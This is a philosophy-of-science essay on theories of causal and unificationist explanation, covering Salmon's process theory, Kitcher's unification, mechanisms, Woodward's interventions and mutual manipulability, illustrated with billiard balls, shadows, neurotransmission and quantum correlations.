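Kitcher argues that shadows can pass Salmon's test. Suppose a car scrapes against a stone wall. From then on, its shadow has a new characteristic, being the shadow of a scratched car, and keeps it without further intervention. The case can also meet Salmon's definition of a causal interaction, even though nothing seems to have interacted with the shadow. Suppose the shadow falls on the same wall and, at the moment of the scrape, its edge touches a certain stone only because the car came close enough to scrape. Afterwards the shadow belongs to a scratched car and the stone has the characteristic of having been in that shadow, and neither would be true if they hadn't met. Almost any two paths that cross will count as interacting by this definition, since each acquires the characteristic of having crossed the other.

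If Salmon refused to count such contrived characteristics, he would need to say which characteristics are genuine, and contrived predicates had already caused the same trouble for Friedman and for Kitcher himself. Kitcher also gives an example with nothing contrived in it. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink in the sun, and somebody throws an object so that it lands across the edge of the vehicle's shadow and slides along at the same speed. This changes the shadow's outline, and the change lasts because the object keeps pace without another push. Salmon admitted that similar cases had been bothering him for some time. In his own version, a truck dents its roof on an overhanging branch, and its shadow has a dent from then on.

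### Conserved quantities

Salmon's definitions depended on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and he disliked such claims because he thought their truth varied with context. Phil Dowe offered a way to do without them in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). A *conserved quantity* is one whose total stays the same in a closed system, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. Salmon adopted a version of Dowe's theory, and by 1997 his definitions were these:

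- A causal interaction is an intersection of world lines (paths through space and time) that involves an exchange of a conserved quantity.
- A causal process is the world line of an object that transmits some non-zero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment of its history.
- A process transmits a quantity between A and B if and only if it has a fixed amount of it at A, at B and at every stage in between, with no interactions on the way that exchange that quantity.

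A shadow has a size, a shape and a speed, but no energy, momentum or charge, so it isn't a causal process even if it acquires a lasting dent. The patches of wall that a moving spotlight illuminates do contain energy, but the lamp has to keep supplying it, so the third definition excludes them as well. Dowe thinks the third definition is unnecessary, because a causal process need only be an object that possesses such a quantity, and a succession of different patches of wall isn't an object. Salmon objects that this relies on an unexplained notion of what makes something the same object over time. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a boat is still the same object after all its planks have been replaced.

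Hitchcock tried to revive the problem with a shadow that moves across an evenly charged metal plate. The shaded area stays the same size, so it always contains the same amount of charge. Salmon answered that the charge belongs to the plate. If the shadow carried charge of its own, the charge in each region would rise when the shadow arrived and fall when it left, but it stays constant.

This seems a good answer, but Hitchcock also has a more general worry. A quantity is conserved if it stays constant in a closed system, and a closed system is presumably one that has no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, the definition of causation is circular. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Salmon did, to answer Hume by defining causes in purely physical terms, but it matters less to someone who only wants a reliable way to recognize causal processes, which is how Hitchcock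 recommends using the theory.

The theory also implies that an event that doesn't happen can't cause anything. Dowe accepts this in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*. He begins with the fact that one morning he didn't throw a rock through the window across the road. No energy passes from an unthrown rock to the window, so on this theory his not throwing it didn't cause the window to stay intact. Most people could accept that, but they may find it harder to accept that a gardener who stops watering the plants doesn't cause their death.

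### Chalk on a billiard ball

Hitchcock's main objection would stand even if all these definitions were perfect. A pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, leaving a spot of blue chalk on it, and the cue ball knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue ball's momentum helps explain why the eight ball went in, but the chalk spot doesn't. Yet both are marks in Salmon's sense, since the cue stick gave both to the ball and the ball kept both as it rolled. A description of the causal network identifies the rolling ball as a causal process, but it doesn't specify which of the ball's properties mattered.

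Appealing to conserved quantities doesn't help much. Chalk marks aren't conserved quantities, but the cue ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, and in Hitchcock's example only its linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ends up. The objection even applies to Salmon's own counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim. When John Jones swallows birth control pills, they dissolve and enter his bloodstream. These are genuine causal processes, but tracing them doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant.

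In 1997 Salmon accepted that the criticism was sound. He compared his network to a map of telephone lines, which shows who is connected to whom and nothing about the messages. His remedy was to bring the probabilities back. Among shots in which the cue ball has the same momentum and direction, the eight ball goes in just as often with chalk as without:

P(sinks | momentum, direction, chalk) = P(sinks | momentum, direction)

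Salmon now held that neither probabilities nor processes explain anything on their own, and that "both are indispensable". An example from Ellis Crasnow shows why processes are needed. A businesswoman usually reaches her office at nine and makes instant coffee. On days when she takes an earlier bus, she finds a colleague from another site and freshly brewed coffee. Both are more probable when she takes the early bus, but no process runs from the bus to the coffee. The common cause of all three is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before.

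The combination rules out the chalk as irrelevant as long as chalk and momentum sometimes vary separately. Suppose instead that harder strokes always leave more chalk, so that each amount of chalk goes with exactly one momentum. We could no longer tell the two apart from observed frequencies, or from the causal process, since the same ball carries both. We could still find out which one matters by wiping the ball after the stroke, but Salmon's account can treat this experiment only as a source of further frequencies.

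### Parts and activities

Salmon drew his examples almost entirely from physics. From the 1990s on, philosophers who became known as the *new mechanists* started instead from biology, and from what biologists mean when they say they have found a mechanism. In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the best-known definition in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), where mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one.

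Their example is chemical neurotransmission, by which one nerve cell passes a signal to another across a narrow gap. At the start, the sending cell has a store of signalling molecules (the transmitter) in tiny sacs near its end, and there is far more calcium outside the cell than inside. The textbook account then goes through these stages:

1. A brief electrical pulse travels along the sending cell and arrives at its end.
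2. The change in voltage opens channels in the cell's membrane, and calcium flows in.
3. The calcium binds to proteins that hold the sacs against the membrane, and the sacs fuse with it.
4. The sacs spill their transmitter into the gap, and the molecules drift across.
5. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell. These let charged particles through, which changes that cell's voltage.
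6. Enzymes break the transmitter down, or cells absorb it, and the gap is clear for the next signal.

The entities include channels, sacs and receptors, and the activities include opening, fusing and binding. A list of the entities wouldn't explain the signal, because their organization matters too. If the calcium channels were at the other end of the cell, or the transmitter came out before the pulse arrived, the same parts would not pass the signal on. Most of the steps also have their own mechanisms. A channel opens because part of a protein shifts when the voltage changes, and a biologist can then ask how the voltage causes that shift.

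What counts as part of a mechanism depends on the phenomenon. The cell's nucleus is central to how the cell makes proteins but plays no part in passing on a single signal, even though it lies inside the same membrane as the calcium channels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism in this sense can involve chance and feedback, and its parts can be scattered. Many philosophers have dropped the requirement that the changes be regular. Neurotransmission suggests why, since at some connections in the brain most of the pulses that arrive release no transmitter.

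The new mechanists disagreed about what makes an activity causal. Machamer, Darden and Craver thought that specific verbs such as "push" and "attract" describe causes well enough, and that a general theory of causation would add little. Glennan wanted to explain causation in terms of mechanisms. On his account, roughly, one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. Critics called this circular, since his mechanisms consist of parts that interact causally. He can reply that each interaction has a mechanism at a lower level, but the series of levels has to stop at fundamental physics, where by definition no further mechanism exists.

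Neither view solves the problem of the chalk. The cue ball pushes the eight ball and the blue spot doesn't. But the cue ball is heavy, has a blue spot, carries a slight charge and moves at a certain speed, and saying that it pushes the eight ball doesn't specify which of these features the result depends on.

### Interventions

Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) treats wiping the ball as the key to causation. The idea is that causes are things that somebody could in principle use to change their effects. For this to work, the change has to be of the right kind. Woodward's full conditions for an *intervention* on a variable *X*, with respect to another variable *Y*, amount to this:

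- The intervention changes *X*.
- While it lasts, it alone determines *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* have no influence.
- If it affects *Y* at all, it does so only by way of *X*.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of *Y* that acts by a route bypassing *X*.

*X* is a cause of *Y* if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. A relationship between the two is *invariant* if it would still hold under at least some interventions on *X*. The relationship between barometer readings and storms isn't invariant, because it stops holding when someone moves the needle.

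Wiping off the chalk after the stroke is an intervention on the chalk, and the eight ball still goes in. Playing a softer shot also leaves less chalk on the ball, but it isn't an intervention on the chalk, because it affects the eight ball by another route, through the momentum. This is why Woodward can separate the two even if they have always varied together. If the collision is head-on and no energy is lost, mechanics gives the speed of the eight ball, *v*₂, from the speed of the cue ball, *v*₁, and the masses of the two balls:

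*v*₂ = 2*m*₁*v*₁ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

When a cue ball moving at 3 metres per second hits an eight ball of equal mass, the eight ball leaves at 3 metres per second. If the cue ball's speed is halved, the eight ball leaves at 1.5 metres per second. If the cue ball's mass is halved instead, the eight ball leaves at 2 metres per second. The formula gives a different outcome for each change in speed or mass, and it has no variable for the ball's colour.

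Woodward had already argued in 1979 that an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A student who can only recite a derivation can't answer them. Hitchcock recommends Woodward's 1979 work as a better approach to relevance.

A relationship can be invariant without being a law. The formula for the two balls fails if the cue ball shatters, but it holds over a wide range of speeds and masses, which is enough to explain ordinary shots. Mendel's law of segregation also has exceptions but holds under many changes to the organisms and their surroundings. Woodward can therefore accept explanations in biology without first settling what a law of nature is. He can also count the gardener's neglect as a cause, since watering the plants would have kept them alive.

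However, "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward admits this but denies that it makes his definition viciously circular. To find out whether chalk affects the eight ball, we need to know that the cloth that wipes it off doesn't also nudge the ball, but we don't need to know in advance whether the chalk matters. That is a fair description of how experiments work, but the definition doesn't answer Hume's question, because nobody who lacked the idea of causation could acquire it from this definition.

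Salmon's appeal to processes also keeps one advantage over interventionism. He describes a window that a stray bullet shatters just before a baseball would have broken it. The window would have broken even without the bullet, so a simple test of whether the breaking depended on the bullet would wrongly rule it out as the cause. Salmon needs only to observe that the ball never touched the glass. Interventionists have to ask the more elaborate question of whether the window would have broken without the bullet if the ball had still failed to reach it. It wouldn't have, so the bullet is the cause, but it is easier to choose the right question if one already knows which object hit the window.

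Several new mechanists adopted Woodward's ideas. In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation* (2002), Glennan argues that the defects of Salmon's view come from an inadequate concept of mechanism, and he replaces his own earlier "direct causal laws" with invariant generalizations. Woodward adds that it should be possible to change how one component behaves without changing the rules that govern the others. For example, the arrow poison curare blocks the receptors on muscle cells, so the muscle no longer responds, but the nerve continues to release its transmitter.

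### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Interventions show which variables affect which others, but they don't obviously show which parts make up a mechanism. The parts together are the mechanism and change at the same time as it does, so they don't cause it the way a ball causes a window to break. Salmon had distinguished the constitutive aspect of explanation but hadn't developed it, so how to identify a mechanism's parts was still an open question when Craver took it up in *Explaining the Brain* (2007).

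Craver's answer was the *mutual manipulability* test, which he based on experiments that neuroscientists actually do. A component belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if it meets three conditions:

- It is a part of the system that shows the phenomenon.
- Some intervention on the component's activity changes the phenomenon.
- Some intervention on the phenomenon changes the component's activity.

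Calcium entry passes the test for neurotransmission because the signal fails to cross when an experimenter blocks the calcium channels, and calcium flows in when the experimenter makes the cells signal. A component must meet both conditions. Stopping a person's heart would prevent them from recalling a word, but recalling a word has little effect on the heart, so the heart is a background condition and not a component. Conversely, repeated signalling switches on certain genes in the receiving cell, but blocking those genes doesn't stop the signal from crossing, so their activity is a by-product.

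Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition, since some genuine components fail it. For example, if a cell has two kinds of channel and either can compensate for the loss of the other, blocking one may change nothing.

The more serious objection concerns the third condition, which requires an intervention on the phenomenon to affect the component only by way of the phenomenon. Calcium entry is part of signalling, so nobody can make the cells signal first and have the signalling then cause calcium to enter. Whatever produces the whole process also produces its parts. Critics, including Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini, call such interventions "fat-handed" because they change several relevant variables at once. If the critics are right, the test requires interventions that Woodward's definition rules out. Loosening the definition to allow them would make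 the whole count as a cause of its own parts, which Craver denies.

Baumgartner and his colleagues use this difficulty as the basis for their own test of constitution. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, call this the "no de-coupling" account. On this account, scientists never manage to change the phenomenon without changing some of its components, and the best explanation is that the components constitute the phenomenon. The inference is reasonable, but it makes constitution something researchers postulate to explain repeated failures, whereas they usually think they are finding parts by manipulating them.

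Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), reply that the experiments never involved an intervention on the whole in the first place. A phenomenon such as neurotransmission has an input, the arriving pulse, and an output, the changed voltage in the receiving cell. An experimenter who "makes the cells signal" intervenes on the input and observes that calcium enters. An experimenter who blocks the channels intervenes on the calcium and observes that the output disappears. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about events that happen one after the other:

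arriving pulse → calcium entry → changed voltage

On this view, a relevant part is one whose activity lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen had proposed something similar in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). Mutual manipulability then becomes a way of gathering evidence that a part has this position, rather than a definition of a component. The calcium entry that one experiment blocks must be the same activity that the other detects. Otherwise the two experiments might reveal unrelated effects of calcium.

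This reply removes the impossible interventions and accounts well for what the neuroscientist does in the lab. It works best for phenomena that have a clear beginning and end. How it applies to a cell that holds its voltage steady, with no particular input or output, is less clear. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), dispute the claim that the new theory keeps the spirit of the old one. Craver originally aimed to describe a relation that explains without being causal, and to separate the parts that stand in it from those that don't. If being a component now means lying on a causal path from input to output, a constitutive explanation looks much like an etiological one that covers a shorter time inside the system.

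## Whether causal order or unifying order is more basic

Woodward's definition leaves open where the idea of causation comes from. Kitcher argues that it comes from explanation, and that the "because" of causation is "always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". In his view, people say that a flagpole causes its shadow because the most unified account of the world derives shadows from poles, and there is no further causal fact that the derivation has to get right. Causal theorists hold instead that the pole produces the shadow however anyone derives one from the other, and that a derivation explains the shadow only if it follows the causal order.

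The dispute matters even though the two sides mostly agree about which explanations are good. If causal order is more basic, Kitcher's criteria are at best a guide to explanations whose correctness depends on causes. If unifying order is more basic, every claim about mechanisms relies on a theory of unification that the mechanists haven't supplied.

Kitcher supports his view with a story about our remote ancestors, which he admits is fanciful. They begin with unconnected beliefs. As they organize these beliefs, they come to see some phenomena as dependent on others, and they build this order into their language. Their children learn it along with the words, and later generations revise it in search of greater unity. In this story, nobody has to discover causes from scratch, which Hume had made to look impossible.

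A causal theorist might say instead that people learn about causes from experiments. Kitcher objects that a controlled experiment needs two groups that are alike in every respect that could matter, and that judging what could matter requires causal knowledge. Experiments can therefore add to causal knowledge but can't be its original source. He is right about this, but the objection doesn't establish where the first causal beliefs came from. They might have come from organizing other beliefs, or from pushing things and being pushed. So his case depends on whether he can recover the causal order from unification alone.

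### The tower and its shadow

Kitcher applies this to the flagpole problem, using a tower instead of a pole. Scientists explain the size of almost anything with what he calls *origin-and-development* explanations, which derive an object's present size from how it came to exist and what has changed it since. For a tower, the premises describe what the builder planned, whether the plan worked, and whether the structure has changed since. The derivation for a star or a mountain range is much longer but follows the same pattern.

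Suppose somebody also wants to derive heights from shadows. If they add a shadow pattern to the existing one, they use two patterns where one is enough, because the existing pattern already yields the height of every tower. If they use the shadow pattern alone, they lose the height of every object that casts no shadow. In a city with 100 towers, 60 of them under cloud, the shadow pattern gives 40 heights and the origin-and-development pattern gives 100. We can therefore conclude, without mentioning causes, that deriving a tower's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height, because it makes the whole system less unified.

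An obvious repair is to appeal to the shadow that an object *would* cast. Even a tower in the dark is disposed to cast a shadow of a certain length if somebody shines a lamp on it. Kitcher argues that this repair becomes absurd when it is extended to other objects. To measure them by their shadows, somebody would have to coat a pane of glass with something opaque, unroll the lining of an embryo's gut, and coat and irradiate a molecule of DNA. The supposedly single pattern would then rely on a long list of different dispositions joined by "or", so his ban on contrived predicates excludes it.

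The ban is the weak point because it needs a reason to count casting a shadow in sunlight and absorbing radiation under a coating as different dispositions, while the origins of a tower and of a star count as the same sort of thing. The natural answer is that the physical processes differ, but that is a causal judgment. Kitcher instead has to say that the community's language already marks the difference, and that earlier rounds of unification introduced it.

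Kitcher's treatment does handle well a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which the length of a tower's shadow seems to explain the tower's height because the builder wanted a shadow of that length. Kitcher points out that this answer works only because it reveals something about the builder's plans, which makes it a fragment of an origin-and-development explanation.

Kitcher also finds one-way explanations in mathematics, where nothing causes anything. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining its members, such as addition. One member leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does, and every member has an inverse that undoes it, as −3 undoes 3. The rule must also give the same result however the members are bracketed. It follows that an equation such as *a* + *x* = *b* never has more than one solution. For finite sets, mathematicians can also argue in reverse, from the uniqueness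 of solutions to the existence of a zero and inverses, yet they regard the usual axioms as more basic. Kitcher thinks this is because only the derivation from the axioms still works for infinite sets. The reverse derivation fails, for example, for the positive whole numbers. Equations of this form never have more than one solution there (3 + *x* = 5 has one and 3 + *x* = 2 has none), but the set contains no zero or negative numbers. This is good evidence that some explanatory asymmetries aren't causal, but it doesn't show that the causal ones work the same way.

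### Deriving the past from the future

Kitcher's method requires the wrong-way derivation to cover fewer cases than the right-way one. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unification can't by itself account for the direction of explanation, and that the theory has much the same problem as Hempel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with the solar system. Given the positions, velocities and masses of the planets today, an astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive where they will be in a century, or use the same information about the planets in a century to derive where they are now. Most people think only the forward derivation explains anything.

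A falling ball shows how exactly forward and backward derivations match. If the acceleration due to gravity is 10 metres per second squared, a ball released at a height of 20 metres falls ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 metres in two seconds and reaches the ground at 20 metres per second. Working backward, a ball at ground level, falling at 20 metres per second, was two seconds earlier at a height of 20 × 2 − ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 metres, and its speed was 20 − 10 × 2 = 0. Both derivations use the same law, and each needs one position, one velocity and one interval of time. Since every forward derivation has a backward partner, the two patterns yield the same number of conclusions, and neither is more stringent.

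The same problem arises for the tower. Suppose a tower will be 50 metres tall next year and nothing will change its height before then. Then the tower is 50 metres tall now. This pattern derives an object's present size from its future, and it needs neither sunlight nor a contrived list of dispositions. It covers anything that will still exist later, and even a demolished tower leaves rubble. The origin-and-development pattern keeps some advantage, since it can go back to the builder's plans and the tower's future contains nothing comparable, but it does not beat this pattern as easily as it beat the derivation from the shadow.

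Kitcher could answer that scientists also explain processes whose earlier states can't be derived from their later ones. Nobody can derive the shapes of melted ice cubes from the puddle they left, but the ice cubes and the warmth of the room do imply a puddle. If one pattern covers every derivation from earlier to later, it yields more conclusions than its reverse. But it would be strange if Mars's position today explained its position tomorrow because the shapes of ice cubes can't be derived from puddles. The past is also sometimes easier to derive than the future. A footprint is evidence that somebody walked by, though nobody could have predicted the footprint from the state of the sand an hour before.

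Another reply is to accept the result. Perhaps fundamental physics gives the two derivations equal explanatory value, in which case a theory of explanation should do the same. This has some appeal, since Newton's equations don't distinguish past from future and Salmon's mark test supplied no direction either. Interventionists do get a direction, because a nudge to Mars today would change its position tomorrow and not yesterday, but they get it by treating the nudge as outside interference that leaves the past as it was. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, this reply isn't Kitcher's. He claims to derive ordinary causal judgments from unification, and ordinary people judge that the past produces the future. Barnes's objection therefore seriously damages the claim that causal order comes from unifying order, but does much less damage to the weaker claim that unification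 is one of the things that make an explanation good.

### Why neon is inert

Kitcher argues that causal theorists face a corresponding problem when they try to say which mechanism is fundamental. His example is the inertness of the noble gases, such as neon and argon. An atom's electrons occupy shells, and atoms bond by transferring or sharing electrons in ways that fill their outermost shells. The outermost shells of noble gas atoms are already full, so these atoms cannot bond this way.

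Salmon would say that this explanation identifies the mechanism at work in every instance of the regularity. Kitcher asks how anyone could pick that mechanism out from the instances. The complete causal history of some neon in a flask with chlorine includes the full shells, but also the masses of the atoms, their speeds, their collisions with the glass, and the fact that no bonds form. Tracing more flasks only produces more histories of this kind. The shells stand out because a general theory of bonding, which also covers the elements that do combine, refers to shells throughout. Kitcher concludes that explanation has to work *top-down*, from the most general theory to the mechanisms it treats as fundamental, and from there to the causes in a particular flask. *Bottom-up* accounts start with causes in particular cases and assemble theories from them.

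This is a strong argument against Salmon's original theory, which gave no way to tell what properties of a process mattered. It works less well against Woodward. If a chemist strips one electron from an argon atom, the resulting ion will pull a hydrogen atom out of a hydrogen molecule, which a neutral argon atom won't do. The ion also differs from the atom in charge, but a potassium ion has the same charge and full shells like argon's, and it doesn't break up hydrogen molecules. This comparison points to the missing electron rather than the charge, and it doesn't require a survey of all chemistry.

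A defender of Kitcher can reply that the chemist surely thought of comparing electrons because of the general theory. But a theory that guides the choice of experiments can also mislead. Chemists once took full electron shells to mean that noble gases form no compounds. In 1962 Neil Bartlett noticed that a xenon atom gives up an electron about as easily as an oxygen molecule does, and he knew that oxygen reacts with platinum hexafluoride. He mixed xenon with the same substance and obtained a solid compound. His reasoning was itself unifying, since he treated xenon and oxygen as two cases of the same thing. Still, whether the xenon reacted didn't depend on how neatly the result would fit into a general theory.

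Kitcher considers a related worry from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what happens if the world isn't unified. The basic causes might be many and varied, and somebody looking for the fewest patterns would then impose an order that isn't there. Salmon can accept this possibility, because he thinks that science has found a small number of pervasive mechanisms but might have found many. Kitcher can't treat unity as a lucky discovery, because he holds that unification is what makes explanations correct. He replies that there are no causal truths independent of the search for order, and that causes are whatever the explanations at the ideal limit of inquiry refer to. On this view, inquiry may still end with a great many patterns, but the world can't contain a cause that the final account leaves out.

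This reply is consistent but hard to accept. Suppose that lightning killed the last beetle of some species and no trace survives. No future inquirer will derive the beetle's death from the lightning. A causal theorist will say that the lightning killed it all the same. Kitcher also defines truth by the limit of inquiry, so he would have to deny that it is true that lightning struck. Most people will be more confident that lightning struck than they are in any theory of truth that requires them to deny it.

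### A balloon on an aircraft

Salmon, who spent much of his career on the causal side, came to think that the two accounts are compatible. He tells of a friend who was on a plane waiting to take off, across the aisle from a boy with a helium balloon. The boy guessed that the balloon would move backwards when the plane accelerated, but the friend said it would move forwards. A flight attendant bet the friend a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong, and lost.

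One explanation uses air pressure. As the plane speeds up, the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air, so the pressure is higher at the back than at the front. This difference pushes everything in the cabin forwards, with just enough force on each region to make the air in it keep up with the plane. For example, a balloon 30 centimetres across displaces about 17 grams of air but has a mass of perhaps 6 grams. It gets the same push as 17 grams of air would, so it accelerates faster and moves ahead of the air around it.

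The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence, according to which an acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field. A cabin that accelerates forwards at 2.5 metres per second squared is like a stationary cabin with some extra gravity pulling towards the tail. Helium balloons move against gravity, so this one moves towards the nose.

The two explanations also give the same angle for the string. On the pressure account, the air's surplus push, which is enough for 17 − 6 = 11 grams, has a forward part proportional to the plane's acceleration and an upward part proportional to ordinary gravity. The string therefore leans forwards at an angle whose tangent is 2.5 / 9.8, or about 14 degrees. On the gravity account, the ordinary and the extra gravity combine into a single pull tilted 14 degrees towards the tail, and the string points the opposite way.

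Salmon regards both explanations as legitimate and neither as intrinsically superior. He thinks the choice depends on the audience, since a boy can follow an explanation based on pressure more easily than one based on Einstein's principle of equivalence. This is sensible, but the two explanations also depend on each other in a way that he doesn't bring out. To infer from the principle that the balloon will move forwards, we must already know that balloons rise, and they rise because air pressure is greater lower down. The pressure explanation, in turn, makes it look like a coincidence that the balloon's string, the surface of a cup of coffee and a coat on a hook all tilt by 14 degrees.

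His other everyday example favours general laws more. A baby can rock and bounce a carriage along a smooth floor when the brakes are on, but hardly at all when they are off. Somebody could, in principle, add up every force between the baby and the carriage during one afternoon and show that they cancel. The law of conservation of momentum gives the answer at once, because nothing outside the baby and carriage pushes them along when the wheels roll freely. If an 8-kilogram baby lurches 12 centimetres towards the front of a 16-kilogram carriage, the carriage rolls back 4 centimetres, and it returns when the baby does. The law also implies that no other style of bouncing would have worked, whereas adding up the forces covers only the bouncing that took place that afternoon.

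### Terms for peace

Salmon concludes that scientific understanding has at least two aspects: fitting a phenomenon into a comprehensive picture of the world, and knowing how things work by finding the mechanisms inside them. We can explain why a penny conducts electricity by saying that it is made of copper, which is a conductor. To explain *how* it conducts, we have to describe the electrons that move freely through the metal. Neither aspect is a feeling, and the right world-picture is the one that the evidence supports best, even if another is more satisfying.

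Salmon fits the two aspects together using an idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. An *ideal explanatory text* would contain everything relevant to why something happened, in full detail and with all the laws. Scientists rarely try to write out the whole text, and instead fill in the parts that interest them. Salmon suggests that they can read it either from the bottom up or from the top down.

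This settles any dispute about what to tell the boy on the plane, but not whether causal or unifying order is more basic, because something has to determine what belongs in the text. If the text records causal facts that would hold whether or not they unified anything, it is a causal theorist's text, and unification is one way of reading it. If statements belong there because they are part of the best-unified account, the text is what Kitcher calls the explanatory store.

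In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation*, Glennan argues from the mechanists' side that mechanistic explanations can themselves provide understanding by unification. This is plausible, because mechanisms come in types. A biologist who has worked out how one nerve cell signals to another has a model that applies to an enormous number of similar junctions. But the model unifies these junctions because they are alike, so causal order is more basic, and the proposal supports the mechanists more than it reconciles the two sides. The proposal also needs an account of when two mechanisms are of the same type. Some junctions release glutamate and others release acetylcholine. Whether these are one type or two depends on which differences a biologist may ignore, and studying a single junction won't settle that.

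A unificationist can offer the opposite terms, by accepting causal explanations and ranking them lower. Understanding, the argument goes, is partly local, a grasp of why one particular thing happens, and partly global, a matter of how few things remain unexplained. Citing a cause helps locally but raises the question of what caused the cause, so the number of mysteries stays the same. A unifying theory can help in both ways. Kepler found that for every planet the square of the period *T*, divided by the cube of the orbit's average radius *a*, gives the same number. Newton's theory derives this along with the tides and the fall of apples, and it also says what the number is:

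*T*² / *a*³ = 4π² / *G*(*M* + *m*)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the sun's mass and *m* the planet's. The formula also corrects Kepler. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio is about 0.1 percent lower than that of a very light planet. On this view, unification is the general framework, and the best explanation both unifies and has derivations that follow causes.

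The Kepler's law example shows that a person can learn more about a single regularity by seeing what it shares with others. The claim about the number of mysteries is weaker, because citing a cause can also leave fewer things unexplained. Low air pressure, for example, accounts for both the falling barometer and the storm. And under these terms, only the causal part of the account rules out explaining a tower's height by its shadow. Unification might still be worth more than knowledge of causes, but if it depends on that knowledge to rule out the shadow explanation, it isn't more basic.

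### Correlations without a mechanism

The two accounts are easiest to reconcile where both kinds of explanation exist. Salmon thinks quantum mechanics supplies cases where only one does, and he recommends the physicist David Mermin's clear account of them. In Mermin's version, a source sends pairs of particles to two detectors a long way apart. Each detector has a switch, which an experimenter sets at random to one of three positions, and it flashes red or green when a particle arrives. Whenever the two switches have the same setting, the colours match. Over all the runs, the colours match half the time.

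The natural causal explanation is that both particles leave the source with the same instructions, such as "red for settings 1 and 2, green for setting 3". The two switches have nine possible combinations of settings. With these instructions, the colours match in five of them, the three in which the settings are the same, plus 1 with 2 and 2 with 1. Any other mixture of red and green also gives five, and instructions with a single colour give nine. So the colours should match in at least 5/9 of the runs, or about 56 percent. Quantum mechanics predicts 50 percent, and experiments by Alain Aspect and others have supported it against local explanations like this one.

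Interventions don't reveal a cause either. Each detector flashes red half the time, however the experimenter sets the other one. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics does include a mechanism, but it acts instantly across any distance, which is not the kind of process Salmon had in mind.

Quantum theory nevertheless derives the correlations from a few general principles that apply to everything else in its domain. Salmon concludes that it explains them in the unifying sense but not in the causal one, whereas in 1984 he had given only the negative answer. Since only the unifying explanation is available, the dispute is no longer about emphasis, and nobody can settle it by choosing the explanation that suits the audience. Somebody who thinks that causal order is basic can say that the theory predicts the correlations without explaining them, while a unificationist can say that nothing is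 left to explain and that people demand a mechanism only because they are used to objects like billiard balls. Unification again gives no direction of explanation, since one can calculate the odds for the right-hand detector from the result on the left or the other way round, but in this case there may well be no direction to find.

### What people look for when they explain

Psychologists have drawn on the philosophers' ideas to test how explaining affects learners. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed people eight robots, four from each of two invented categories. People could sort six of the eight correctly by an obvious feature, whether the body was square or round. They could sort all eight by a subtler one, whether the feet were pointed or flat underneath. People who had to explain why each robot belonged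 to its category discovered the foot rule more often than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. Those who described the robots remembered more of their individual details.

A unificationist would expect this, and the experimenters drew on philosophical accounts that treat explanation as subsumption under general patterns. But a causal theorist would expect it too, because a feature shared by every member of a category is a better clue to a common cause than a feature with exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that explaining could impair learning when the patterns had exceptions, because explainers tended to overgeneralize. So people's search for broad patterns is not evidence that the world contains them.

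Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied people's grasp of mechanisms in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, sixteen graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and helicopters. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of the devices worked, and gave themselves lower ratings. In other studies, Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms much more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or the plots of films. These results support Salmon's warning, and Hempel and Oppenheim's before him, that feeling satisfied is not the same as understanding. They don't show that understanding consists in knowing mechanisms, because the experimenters assumed this when they tested understanding by asking how devices work.

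Other experiments concern which causal explanations people prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lombrozo's evidence that people favour relationships that continue to hold when circumstances change. It also cites evidence from Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng that, for an effect *E* with one candidate cause *C*, they favour the level of description that maximizes this difference:

Δ*p* = P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not-*C*)

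Suppose a man eats 100 meals, 40 of which contain nuts, and he gets a rash after those 40 and no others. Each possible cause can be scored by subtracting the rash rate without it from the rash rate with it. If 10 of the 40 meals contained almonds, almonds score 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Nuts score 1 − 0 = 1. If 80 of the 100 meals, including all those with nuts, contained plant protein, plant protein scores 40/80 − 0 = 0.5. People with this preference would blame nuts. They prefer a broader category, but only until broadening it weakens its connection with the effect.

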